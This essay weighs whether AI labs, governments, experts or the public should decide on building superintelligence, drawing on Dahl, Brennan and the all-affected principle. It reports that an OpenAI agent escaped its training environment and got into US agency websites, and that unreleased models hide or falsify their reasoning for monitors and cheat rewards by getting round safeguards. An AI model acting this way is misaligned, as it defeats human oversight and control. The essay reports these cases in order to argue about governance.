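# Who should decide whether machine intelligence overtakes human judgement: democratic decision and what it would require

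## What is to be decided, and who decides now

Superintelligence usually means an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody had built one by early December 2026, but several companies, known in the field as AI labs, are trying, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. If one of them succeeds, it will affect people who never bought its products and countries whose governments had no part in the work, so the matter is political as well as technical. The question is who is entitled to decide whether machines overtake human judgement, how quickly, and how much decision-making then passes to them. Some people would leave this to those who understand the technology best, others want the public to decide, and a few think that sufficiently capable machines should make the final decision.

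People use "superintelligence" in more than one way. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to the risk of human extinction from AI, defines artificial superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including military and economic ones. "Nearly all" capacities would be a slightly lower bar and probably a more useful one, since a machine could remain worse than people at something minor and still upset every institution they have. The term also has a much looser official use. President Trump told US government agencies on 29 September 2026 to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), so the term may refer to an ordinary chatbot in American government documents written since then.

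Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems, with each generation speeding up the next. An early, partial form of it already exists. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI had reached its highest level since the company began counting in January 2025. Several OpenAI teams had stopped holding office hours for technical problems because AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) now did much of that work. Humans still choose the goals, so the process still depends on them. If it no longer did, a system could pass whatever limit people had in mind before a parliament had scheduled a hearing on the matter.

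Two further terms, handover and takeover, differ only in whether anyone gave permission. In a handover, humans deliberately give AI systems lasting authority over decisions that humans now make. In a takeover, AI systems gain that authority without human permission. Daily life might look much the same under both, at least for a while. A handover also raises the question of whether the people who agreed to it had the right to agree for everyone else.

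Legitimacy is the right to make a decision that binds others, which is different from the decision being correct. A court that convicts the wrong person still had the right to try the case, and a bystander who correctly guesses the culprit has no right to lock anyone up. Similarly, a lab's engineers might be correct that their system is safe enough and still lack the right to impose the remaining risk on several billion strangers. One of the main disagreements between the parties is whether being correct can ever give someone that right.

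### Four decisions

The question "should the public decide about superintelligence?" runs together at least four decisions, and a sensible person could answer them differently:

- whether to build superintelligence at all;
- how far above human ability it may go, and how fast it may get there;
- whether to give machines authority in one field, such as driving or medical diagnosis;
- whether to give machines lasting authority over the direction of society.

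Public debate tends to skip the question of whether to build such machines at all. In *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?*, Lazar and Pascal (2024) complained that the debate over artificial general intelligence (AGI) had been entirely about guardrails, meaning rules that shape how companies build it, and that nobody had asked the public whether it wanted AGI built. They define AGI as a system that matches or beats the median human at any cognitive task. Their point applies with more force to a system well beyond that level.

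Whether to build machine intelligence, how capable to make it and how quickly to get there are separate decisions. Someone might welcome a machine that outperforms the best chemists, because chemists could still check its results, but refuse one whose reasoning no human can follow. Pace matters because reaching the same level of ability over twenty years leaves far more time to write laws, test safeguards and notice mistakes than reaching it in two.

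Authority in a single field is the most familiar of the four. Bodies such as medical regulators and aviation authorities already make such choices, and they can often gather ordinary evidence, such as crash rates with and without a human driver. They can also withdraw permission if people keep the skills to do the job. If they can't withdraw it, granting it is already a handover, though a narrow one. Lasting authority over society's direction is harder in every respect. No regulator has a mandate to grant it, and no trial could show that machines do it "better", because deciding what counts as better is a large part of what politics is for. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that AI executives already disagree in public about how much of this authority to give away.

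The four decisions affect one another. Building a system that its makers can't control could end in a takeover, after which nobody would get to decide what authority machines should have. Permissions granted one field at a time could also add up to something no one would have approved as a whole. So a public that wants a say only over the last decision may also need a say over the earlier ones.

### What "democratic" can mean

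Democracies ordinarily decide such questions through laws passed by elected representatives. Voters can remove representatives who decide badly, but they vote on many issues at once, and AI may barely affect their choice. Companies with a lot of money at stake can also lobby the representatives.

A referendum puts the question to every citizen, which gives the result the clearest authority. But someone has to reduce the matter to a single sentence, and most voters have little reason to spend weeks studying it. Organisers choose the members of a citizens' assembly by lottery (sortition), usually balancing the draw by age, sex, region and education. The members hear evidence, deliberate, and then recommend or decide. They have time to learn about the issue, but the public did not elect them. Countries can also combine these methods, for example by letting an assembly draft a question that the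 whole electorate then answers.

The methods don't suit all four decisions equally well. A limit on capability would need revising as the technology changes, perhaps several times a year, and a referendum is poorly suited to that. Elected representatives, or an agency that answers to them, could do it. Giving machines lasting authority over society looks more like a constitutional change, for which a slow procedure and a high threshold are easier to defend.

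Under any of these methods, the public's answer is only advice unless it binds the companies. Lazar and Pascal write of the labs' own experiments in consulting people that "democratic inputs are not the same as democratic control". A company that invites comments still chooses the questions and can stop asking them.

"Democratizing AI" usually means giving people wide access to the technology. In a post on building AI for broad benefit, OpenAI committed itself to spreading the technology's benefits as widely as possible and empowering people broadly, so that a few companies, governments or individuals do not hold all the power. In another post, on AI futures, it wrote that no single company or oligopoly should control the economy. These aims are reasonable, and broad access may well protect democracy against one threat, the concentration of power. But access does not give people a vote on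 what gets built. Someone who uses a chatbot every day has no more say over whether its maker trains a stronger one than an airline passenger has over which aircraft the airline orders. Wide access and public control can also conflict, because a public with control might choose to restrict access. OpenAI concedes in the post on AI futures that something has gone wrong if any malicious individual can easily do great harm to thousands of people.

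### The labs' own decisions, and OpenAI's call for limits

For now, the labs decide whether to train a stronger model, how strong to make it and when to stop. OpenAI told Fortune that people "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy" its systems. It meant this as reassurance that AI agents were not in charge, but the people making these decisions are OpenAI's own.

The company has since asked for limits on this freedom, including its own. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's statement *People must remain in control of the future*. They call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", so they have mostly decided whether to build. But Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up humanity's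 control over its future, and that they want every leading lab to make the same commitment.

The statement rests on two principles. The first is that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and that these limits should be able to loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. The second is that a lab should have to show that it has sufficient safeguards before it passes each capability threshold. Altman and Brockman suggest that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. They want the same rules for all labs so that the careful ones don't fall behind. Their example is OpenAI's pause in September, when it stopped training and testing its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from its closed training environment. They say the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

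A limit needs a unit, and for this they propose perplexity. The term has nothing to do with the search company of that name. A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it spreads its bets over the possible continuations. Perplexity measures how well it bets on text that it did not see in training:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ )

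Here N is the number of tokens in the text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next at step i. If a model always gives the right token a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2, as though it were choosing between two equally likely options. If the probability is always one tenth, the perplexity is 10. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity. According to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 on a set of OpenAI's internal source code. If that is a natural logarithm, as is usual, the model's perplexity was about 2.7.

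In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that how well a machine guesses the next token indicates how intelligent it is. He thinks nearly all of the clever techniques in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a predictor on an enormous body of text. On this view, measuring the predictor measures the intelligence that those techniques draw on.

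Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes the publication of OpenAI's perplexity scores but points to two weaknesses. Perplexity covers only pretraining, the first phase, in which the model learns from text, and misses the later training that teaches it to reason and act. Scores from different model families are also hard to compare, because labs train on different data and split text into tokens differently. OpenAI's own figures illustrate the first weakness. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and could do far more. If regulators in 2023 had set a limit slightly beyond GPT-4's perplexity, GPT-5.2 could have stayed within it.

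A perplexity score also does not show how a model compares with people, which is what the first principle concerns. Someone has to work out what a model with a given score can do. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of the labs, as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, is more favourable, calling perplexity a natural quantity to track and to set limits around. That seems fair for tracking how quickly one company's models are improving, but perplexity alone would make a poor legal boundary.

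The larger gaps in the statement are political. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs respect it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a short commentary that shares the statement's title, concludes that the statement is a fancy way of saying there are no limits. This is a little harsh, since a duty to demonstrate safeguards before each step would be a real constraint if someone enforced it. Without an enforcer, each lab would judge its own demonstration.

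Altman and Brockman write that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but they do not set out how society would do so. In its 2023 post on the governance of superintelligence, their company, OpenAI, had already said that people around the world should democratically decide on the bounds for AI systems. It admitted that it did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this and promised to experiment, but there is still no such mechanism.

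### What the US government controls

The US government has had a role in a later step, the release of finished models, since 2 June 2026, when the White House issued Executive Order 14409. The order set up a voluntary 30-day review of very capable models before they reach the public. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, officials develop benchmarks, and a model that meets them becomes a "covered frontier model". Its developer then works with the government and selected trusted partners on security. The benchmarks will be classified, so outsiders may never learn what they are. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* points out that the order gives the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, a specific role in designating covered models.

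On paper, no company needs government permission. The White House specified that the order must not be read as authorising "a mandatory governmental licensing, pre-clearance, or permitting requirement", a passage quoted in *AI Security Order Acknowledges Risks, But Stops Short of Regulating Industry*. Just Security pointed out that the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing system anyway without relying on an existing statute or getting a new one from Congress.

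Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department turned to export controls, the rules on passing sensitive technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of a model called Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic was able to restore both models on 1 July. Meanwhile, on 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it would first offer its new GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations, as the government had requested, according to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026). OpenAI added that it did not think this kind of process should become "the long-term default".

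According to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), by mid-July officials were choosing which companies and agencies could use the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official denied to CNBC that the government approves releases. But the Center for American Progress described the arrangement as licensing in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, as journalist Timothy Lee had in June in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026).

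The rules remain secret. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August and declined to publish it. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether a company under review may share a model with foreign governments. Tech Policy Press proposes judging such a system by whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress can find out what makes a model covered. At present they can't. Bills before Congress would add independent audits, security testing and a duty to notify congressional leaders of serious incidents.

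This arrangement is only partly democratic. Trump won an election, so someone who answers to voters is now involved, which would not be true if a company board decided alone. But Congress passed no law to create the system, and voters can hardly judge officials on criteria they are not allowed to see. The review also begins only once a model exists and concerns who may use it, so the lab still decides whether to build the next one and how capable to make it.

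The other federal measure leaves even more to the companies. On 29 September, Trump and six AI firms signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump compared it to a constitution. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The firms agreed to let independent auditors assess whether their systems work as intended, and to try to keep those systems from hacking into others.

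### Models that stay inside the labs

A review before release does not cover models that a lab never releases, and these now include the most capable ones. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe the unreleased models can be safely released. In internal tests, these models had proved difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control. The sources are anonymous, and worried staff may be more likely than others to talk to a reporter, but neither company disputed the central claim in the replies Mills reports.

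Part of the problem is that labs train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards them for passing tests. More capable models are better at earning those rewards by cheating, which can include getting round their safeguards. Researchers used to catch this by reading the reasoning that models write before they answer. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a misleading version for the people who monitor them. This matters for OpenAI's proposal because its first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor the models.

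Employees disagree about what to do. Some think the problem can be fixed, and others want the companies to stop training new models. A third option under discussion is to keep future models for internal use and sell only selected products of their work. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said the company may slow down or hold back even if that hurts the company. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could delay its releases. Several employees fear that executives will put profit first.

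Keeping models internal would protect the public from some kinds of misuse. But a few companies would still be using the strongest systems for AI research, where those systems could help build their successors, and everyone deciding whether to continue would work for those companies.

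## The case for leaving the decision to those who know the technology

The people who run the labs could reply that the right people already hold the decision, because hardly anyone else understands the technology. One AI technologist told Brookings, for *Researchers united*, that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. The number has grown since, but it is still tiny compared with an electorate. Outsiders can't see much of what these people know, because the strongest models are unreleased and the US government's benchmarks are classified. AI also changes so quickly that a legislator who spent the spring learning what it can do would have to start again in the autumn.

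Legislatures are also slow. In February 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, discussed with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel whether representative governments might have input into Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic's AI should behave. Amodei liked the idea but said he "wouldn't do this today because the legislative process is so slow" (quoted in Garrison Lovely, *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, 2026).

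Elected leaders are not reliably more cautious than AI executives, so someone who cared only about caution would sometimes prefer the executives to decide. In September Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the leading companies to slow down. He argued that an extra year or two spent on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong (PBS News, *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time*, 2026). Within days President Trump rejected calls for more oversight (PBS News, *Trump pushes back as AI leaders fuel calls*, 2026).

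### Dahl on nuclear weapons

Political theorists call this kind of arrangement guardianship, meaning rule by those thought best qualified, without the consent of the governed. Plato gave it its best-known form in the *Republic*, and Lenin's party justified its power by claiming to understand the laws of history. The American political scientist Robert Dahl thought nuclear weapons made the best modern case for guardianship, because few subjects were as complex and none could kill as many people. He examined that case in his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons: Democracy versus Guardianship* and in a lecture drawn from it, *Las armas nucleares* (1985). He had already written in 1953 that democratic processes "do not operate effectively" on atomic energy policy, in an essay that Arms Control Wonk (2016) quotes.

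According to Dahl, a guardian needs moral understanding, instrumental knowledge and virtue. Instrumental knowledge is knowledge of how the world works and what a policy would probably lead to. Virtue is the will to pursue the public good instead of one's own. The weapons experts had a good deal of instrumental knowledge, but Dahl saw no reason to think they were better than anyone else at moral judgement, and he suspected that their specialism might even weaken it.

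He offers a choice between two strategies. The first has a substantial chance of preventing nuclear war indefinitely, but if war does come, it would kill virtually everyone in the United States. The second makes war much more likely, but the war would kill about a quarter of the population. Experts can help estimate the probabilities, but their expertise can't settle which strategy to choose. In a hypothetical AI version, building superintelligence quickly would bring cures for major diseases ten years sooner, with a 5% chance of permanently losing control, and building it slowly would cut that chance to 1%. Engineers can argue about whether those percentages are right, but engineering knowledge can't settle how many patients' lives the four-point reduction is worth.

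Experts may not be more consistent than other people when they weigh risks. Dahl cites an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people chose the certain option, but when the experimenters described the same programmes in different but logically identical terms, most chose the gamble. Sophisticated respondents switched as often as naive ones.

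Dahl also doubted that the experts' instrumental knowledge was as good as it looked. American nuclear policy had failed in ways that did not come from ignorance of physics. The United States had put several independently aimed warheads on each missile, although critics warned, mostly from common sense, that the Soviet Union would do the same. It did, and by 1985 the Pentagon was suggesting that both sides go back to single warheads. In 1982 the centre responsible for warning of a nuclear attack on North America still had no reliable emergency power supply. No president could open the briefcase containing the launch codes, because only junior officers, aides and the head of the military office had the combination.

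The labs have also had failures of this sort. OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that its agents had got into websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, as Görgen (2026) recounts in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*. The world's best builders of a system can still be poor at anticipating what it will do on other people's computers.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is imperfect, and one difference counts against the labs. American weapons experts worked under an elected president. Their authority was delegated, in Dahl's terms, so the public could in principle take it back. True guardians would hold authority that the public had given up and could recover only by revolution. Today's labs are in between, because nobody delegated the decision to them but Congress could still take it away with an ordinary law. If a lab built a system that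 nobody could switch off, Congress would lose that option, and the lab would have acted as a true guardian whatever its intentions.

### Does knowing better give anyone the right to rule?

Jason Brennan, a philosopher, prefers the term epistocracy, meaning that a political system distributes power according to competence. In a draft chapter of his book *Against Democracy*, published as *Return of the Philosopher King?* on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, he sets out three premises that another philosopher, David Estlund, attributes to its defenders:

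- at least some political questions have correct answers;
- some citizens know more of these answers, or are better at finding them, than others;
- greater knowledge justifies giving those citizens authority over the rest.

Estlund accepts the first two. That seems right for AI, at least in part, because whether a particular model can escape its test environment has a correct answer, and a few hundred people are much more likely than the rest of us to find it. He rejects the third, which he calls the expert/boss fallacy, and in *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006) he asks the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" If being correct were enough, whether Catholics had a right to rule would depend only on whether Catholicism was true, and if Catholics were powerful enough, they would be the ones deciding whether it was. Estlund's test is whether a wide range of reasonable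 people, including people who are mistaken about the subject, could accept the claim to expertise.

Lab leaders would struggle to pass that test. Landa and Pevnick (2019) describe two standard objections to epistocracy, and both apply here. The first is that reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. On superintelligence, they might be the engineers who train models, academics who study them, security officials or people who know how societies cope with shocks. The second is that a group with superior knowledge may have biases that outweigh that knowledge. Labs recruit from people who are willing to build superintelligence, and a researcher who thinks nobody should build it will usually not apply. So even if every expert inside the labs is honest, they are a skewed sample on whether it should be built.

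Brennan agrees with Estlund about the third premise but thinks epistocracy doesn't need it. He would replace it with what he calls an anti-authority tenet, that if people are ignorant, unreasonable or incompetent about politics, that justifies denying them power over others. On this view, the public has no right to impose incompetent decisions on innocent people, but experts don't need a special right to rule. *Against Democracy* also contains a competence principle, quoted at length in *Against Epistocracy*, a student thesis at Leiden. Under this principle, we should presume it unjust to take away people's lives, liberty or property, or seriously damage their prospects, through decisions made incompetently or in bad faith.

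This is the best argument for keeping the electorate out of the decision. The public's competence on such questions is partly an empirical matter, as is the old claim that groups judge better than individuals. But Brennan's principle isn't limited to voters. A lab that trains a dangerous model puts the prospects of billions of people at risk, and people inside two of the leading labs have said that their strongest models may be impossible to contain. By Brennan's standard, that is at least as worrying as a voter who doesn't know what a language model is.

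Brennan doesn't support guardians either. He thinks an office with a philosopher-king's powers would attract people who wanted to abuse them. His milder proposals include extra votes for better-informed citizens, a lottery to select citizens who would then have to complete some training before they could vote, and a council of experts that could veto laws but not make them. The veto suits AI rather well. A panel of independent scientists could block a training run that a legislature had allowed, but it could not start one that the legislature had forbidden. Landa and Pevnick defend a role for superior competence within representative government, where voters choose the people they think more capable and can later dismiss them.

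### Whose interests, and which experts?

Dahl's third requirement was virtue. According to Brookings, standout AI researchers receive pay packages of $5 million or more a year, and the executives above them have far more at stake. Even sincere people can find it easier to believe that the work should continue when it pays this well. The voluntary accord that six firms signed at the White House in September did little to counter this. According to Görgen, it left audits to the companies' own boards and named no public authority to receive reports or impose penalties.

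Some critics go further and say that the labs' warnings of catastrophe are a sales pitch, or a way to get competitors banned. Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger on AI risk, answers this well in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He points out that many lab leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. He also cites a 2024 survey in which Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research.

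So the warnings are probably sincere, but the labs still have a conflict of interest, because even a worried executive profits from going ahead. The survey also weakens the case for leaving the decision to the labs, because it shows that informed opinion exists outside them. Nor does an estimate of the risk settle what to do about it, since a researcher who puts it at 10% might want an immediate ban or might think the gamble worthwhile.

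Experts disagree about the size and timing of the danger. Nicholas Decker (2026), in *Three Points on AI Safety*, an economics blog post sponsored by an AI company, sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years. Such disagreement is a reason to want several groups of experts, working for different employers, with somebody else choosing between their recommendations, but not a reason to ignore experts.

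Security officials are the other candidates for guardian. They can read classified reports, their pay doesn't depend on selling models, and they have legal powers that no company has. But giving them the decision would put it close to a head of government, which could make it easier for a few people to take control. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous forecaster nonplus (2026) estimates a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Most of that risk involves a head of government. A takeover by an AI company's leader accounts for only about 8 percentage points, mainly because the company's own government could stop it. Nonplus admits that these numbers are largely gut feeling. The reasoning about who can stop whom is more persuasive,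 and it suggests that a company and a government are each safer when the other can check it.

Secrecy makes such checks harder, and officials tend to present it as unavoidable. In *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* (2025), Sterre van Buuren returned to Dahl's subject and tried to separate the limits that nuclear weapons themselves place on democracy from those that governments have chosen. She counts extensive secrecy and the concentration of power in one leader as choices, because they depend on strategic assumptions that a state could change. Speed is more complicated, because a president may have only minutes to decide whether to retaliate against incoming missiles but longer to decide whether to strike first. Van Buuren cites an American estimate from 1985 that a Soviet attack on Europe would have left the president two or three days to make that second decision.

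Something similar probably holds for AI. If a model is escaping, its engineers should shut it down without waiting for a vote. But a lab plans a large training run long in advance, and a legislature could set the conditions for it even earlier. Van Buuren also finds that, whatever reforms are made, a nuclear war could be over before anyone could reverse the decision to start it. If superintelligence can be irreversible in the same way, public control has to come before the system exists.

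### Amodei's appeal to elected governments

Amodei does not defend guardianship, at least in principle. In a television interview in November 2025, he said he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few AI leaders, himself included, deciding the technology's future (Rogelberg, *'I'm deeply uncomfortable'*, 2026). When another interviewer asked in September 2026 whether he would give up the technology to the government, he said he would give it up to "the right combination of governments" (CBS News, *Full transcript of "Face the Nation with Margaret Brennan," Sept. 13, 2026*, 2026). He said a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company could, so he preferred oversight or joint governance by several elected governments. He wasn't sure about handing over the company, and he thought the arrangement would be "the work of years".

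In November, after Axios reported on a view within Anthropic that humanity should give AI systems some decision-making power, Amodei denied wanting people to surrender their free will and said his essays had constantly stressed the need for legitimate democratic processes to govern AI. Lovely replies that such a process would begin by asking whether to build the technology, and that Amodei has already made that decision for everybody else. Lovely asks what people would think of an entrepreneur who built the first nuclear weapon and was merely open to governments having a say in its use. When Anthropic and a nonprofit asked around 1,000 Americans to help rewrite Claude's constitution, the company kept the power to decide what to do with their answers.

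Lovely also predicts, with little evidence, that no public would vote to build a machine meant to replace its labour. His argument about timing is much stronger. Amodei has written that AI amounting to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2027. If joint governance takes years to set up, then on Amodei's own schedule it would start after the decision it was supposed to oversee. The slowness of legislatures is a good reason not to ask Congress to edit Claude's constitution every month, but a much weaker reason to leave Congress out of the decision whether to build superintelligence, which doesn't change from month to month.

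Amodei wants the leading labs to slow down together, but no lab can order its competitors to do so. It can persuade them, or it can ask a government to compel them. This is a further difficulty for the view that the labs can manage alone, because his recommendation depends on public authority where following it would cost companies money. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski (2026) accepts that many lab leaders are thoughtful and serious, but argues that "good intentions are not a governance system" and objects that they "assumed the decision was theirs to make".

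Some insiders fear that involving the public would do more harm than good, because it might produce clumsy laws or a permanent ban. Grace (2026), the survey's lead author, disagrees. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, she argues that stopping AI too much would do minuscule harm compared with stopping it too little, and that a society which paused something so valuable would be unlikely to forget about it. Whether she is right depends on how likely disaster is and on how much a delay would harm people who are ill now. This is the same kind of choice as Dahl's between two strategies, and it has no expert answer either.

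### Alexander's case for keeping careful labs ahead

Alexander's *Against SURA* (2026) is the most developed recent argument for leaving the lead with certain labs. It opposes SURA ("stop unilaterally and raise awareness"), the view that companies that take the danger seriously should stop building AI even if their competitors continue, that their worried employees should quit, and that worried countries should restrict AI even if others keep racing.

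Alexander prefers a general pause, which he calls Plan A. But *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises him as thinking that a pause probably won't happen and that much of humanity's chance of a good outcome lies in Plan C, his name for everything else. Plan C needs people inside the leading companies who understand the danger. If they all resign, less careful people will build the same systems. Decker supports him on economic grounds, because extra monitoring and delay cost money, and a company can afford them only if it is ahead.

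Under Plan C, the careful companies widen their lead. Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, they pause together and put all their effort into making one system safe. They then release it "at the last possible moment" before less careful competitors catch up.

Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that anybody could reason this way. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he reduces the plan to the claim that powerful AI is dangerous, we are the good guys, and so we should build it first. He draws on Alexander's own earlier distinction between asymmetric weapons, such as logical debate, which work better for people who are right, and symmetric ones, such as violence, which work equally well for anyone. He argues that a race to superintelligence is symmetric, since a reckless company or a hostile state can use the same argument and the same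 chips. Buterin thinks AI circles around San Francisco now look for solutions within a small coalition of people who trust one another, when they should look for terms that a much larger coalition could accept.

Alexander replied that he does favour bargaining. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes him as saying that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. The correction is fair and makes Plan C a fallback, but Plan C still has no stage at which anyone outside the companies can refuse.

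Others question whether the choice is as stark as Alexander suggests. Mowshowitz agrees that Plan A may well fail, but he doubts that leaving a lab and raising the alarm does much harm to Plan C. Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, argues that Alexander attacks the weakest version of a unilateral pause. A lab could stop its capability research on its own terms, move the staff to safety work and products, and resume if nobody follows. It would lose some of its lead, but not necessarily all. Irving adds that getting a company to promise to pause only if others do may be harder than it sounds, because somebody must judge from ambiguous evidence whether the others have paused. OpenAI's pause in September, after one of its agents escaped, shows that a lab can stop on its own for at least a short time.

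Alexander is right that if several companies are going to build superintelligence anyway, it is better for the leading one to employ people who are frightened of it. A worried engineer can use this argument to decide whether to resign, but it doesn't give the engineer's employer a right to decide for everyone else. A careful lab could keep its lead while accepting a legislature's decision about when to stop. Alexander's case for going ahead without such a decision depends on his expectation that a general pause won't happen. That is a political forecast, and knowing how to train a model doesn't especially qualify someone to make it.

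## The case for a public decision

Knowing how to train a model may not entitle a lab to decide for everyone else, but that alone doesn't give the public the right to decide. Most people have never thought hard about superintelligence, so anyone who wants the public to decide about it needs to explain why. Philosophers have offered reasons based on equality, the number of people with something at stake, the quality of group decisions, and the danger of letting anyone act alone. These arguments don't all support the same kind of public decision, and one or two may not support a public decision at all.

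### A say for everyone affected

In Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, a billionaire builds an enormous gun in Texas and fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. This gives some countries a milder climate and others worse storms. Fung and Gray use the story in *The All-Affected Principle* to ask who else should have had a say. Even if every American had approved of the gun, the people who got the storms would have had no democratic way to object, and in the novel they resort to spies and, in one country's case, soldiers.

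The all-affected principle is the view that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Fung and Gray trace it to a maxim in the Codex of Justinian, the Roman law code. Robert Dahl, who argued against guardianship over nuclear weapons, thought it was probably the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find.

People are entitled to influence decisions that seriously affect them. Building superintelligence would seriously affect nearly everyone alive, so nearly everyone is entitled to some influence over whether it happens. The labs can hardly dispute that the effects would be so serious and widespread, because their own leaders describe the technology that way.

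The political philosopher Robert Goodin takes the principle further than most. In *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, he argues that neighbours used to vote together because they dealt with each other often, on many matters, and with serious consequences, and that geography was only a stand-in for these dealings. A decision in one country can now affect people on another continent just as seriously, so the same reasons support giving distant strangers a vote. A farmer in Bangladesh can't vote in California, though a system built there could destroy the farmer's livelihood as easily as a Californian's.

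One difficulty with giving a vote to everyone affected is that nobody knows whom a decision will affect until it is made, and making it requires first settling who votes. Goodin (2007) avoids this circle by including everyone whom any possible outcome might affect. On most subjects, the electorate would then quickly become unmanageably large. A Latin American friend of Dahl's suggested, half seriously, that his own people should vote in American elections. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, add that any full version must specify whether it covers actual, probable or possible effects, and whether every interest counts or only the important ones. Superintelligence is unusual in that these choices hardly matter, because the electorate is more or less everybody on any of these readings.

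A better objection is that affecting people isn't always a wrong. *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* raises this objection to arguments for global democracy, which it says are vague about what the wrong is. A new bakery may ruin the old one across the street, but we don't think the old baker should have had a vote on whether it opened. Some philosophers therefore prefer the all-subjected principle, which gives a vote on a law only to the people it binds. A lab doesn't make law by training a model, so on this view the public could claim a say when machines are about to receive authority over people, but perhaps not when a company is only building them.

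The best reply is to narrow the principle, as Warren does in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* by tying it to essential interests in self-development and self-determination. The old baker has lost customers, while someone living under a superintelligence that nobody controls could lose their life, or any say in how their society runs. That difference seems large enough to justify a vote in the second case but not the first.

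The case for a public vote doesn't settle how the vote would work. Goodin wants a new tier of government with limited powers, in which everyone affected across borders elects representatives. He defends giving each person one vote because, over many issues, people's stakes roughly balance out. He admits that this doesn't hold for a body with a single purpose, and a vote on superintelligence would have only one. Everyone has about the same stake in avoiding extinction, but a translator, a cancer patient and an OpenAI shareholder have very different stakes in what happens to jobs or medicine. Goodin also warns that people would exaggerate their stakes if they could get extra votes by doing so.

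No such tier of government exists. Fung and Gray also describe a more modest use of the principle, as a tripwire. When a decision damages people's important interests and they have no influence over it, there is reason to investigate whether something undemocratic is happening. Superintelligence meets this condition about as clearly as anything could, but the principle, used this way, doesn't specify what to do next.

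### Equal standing

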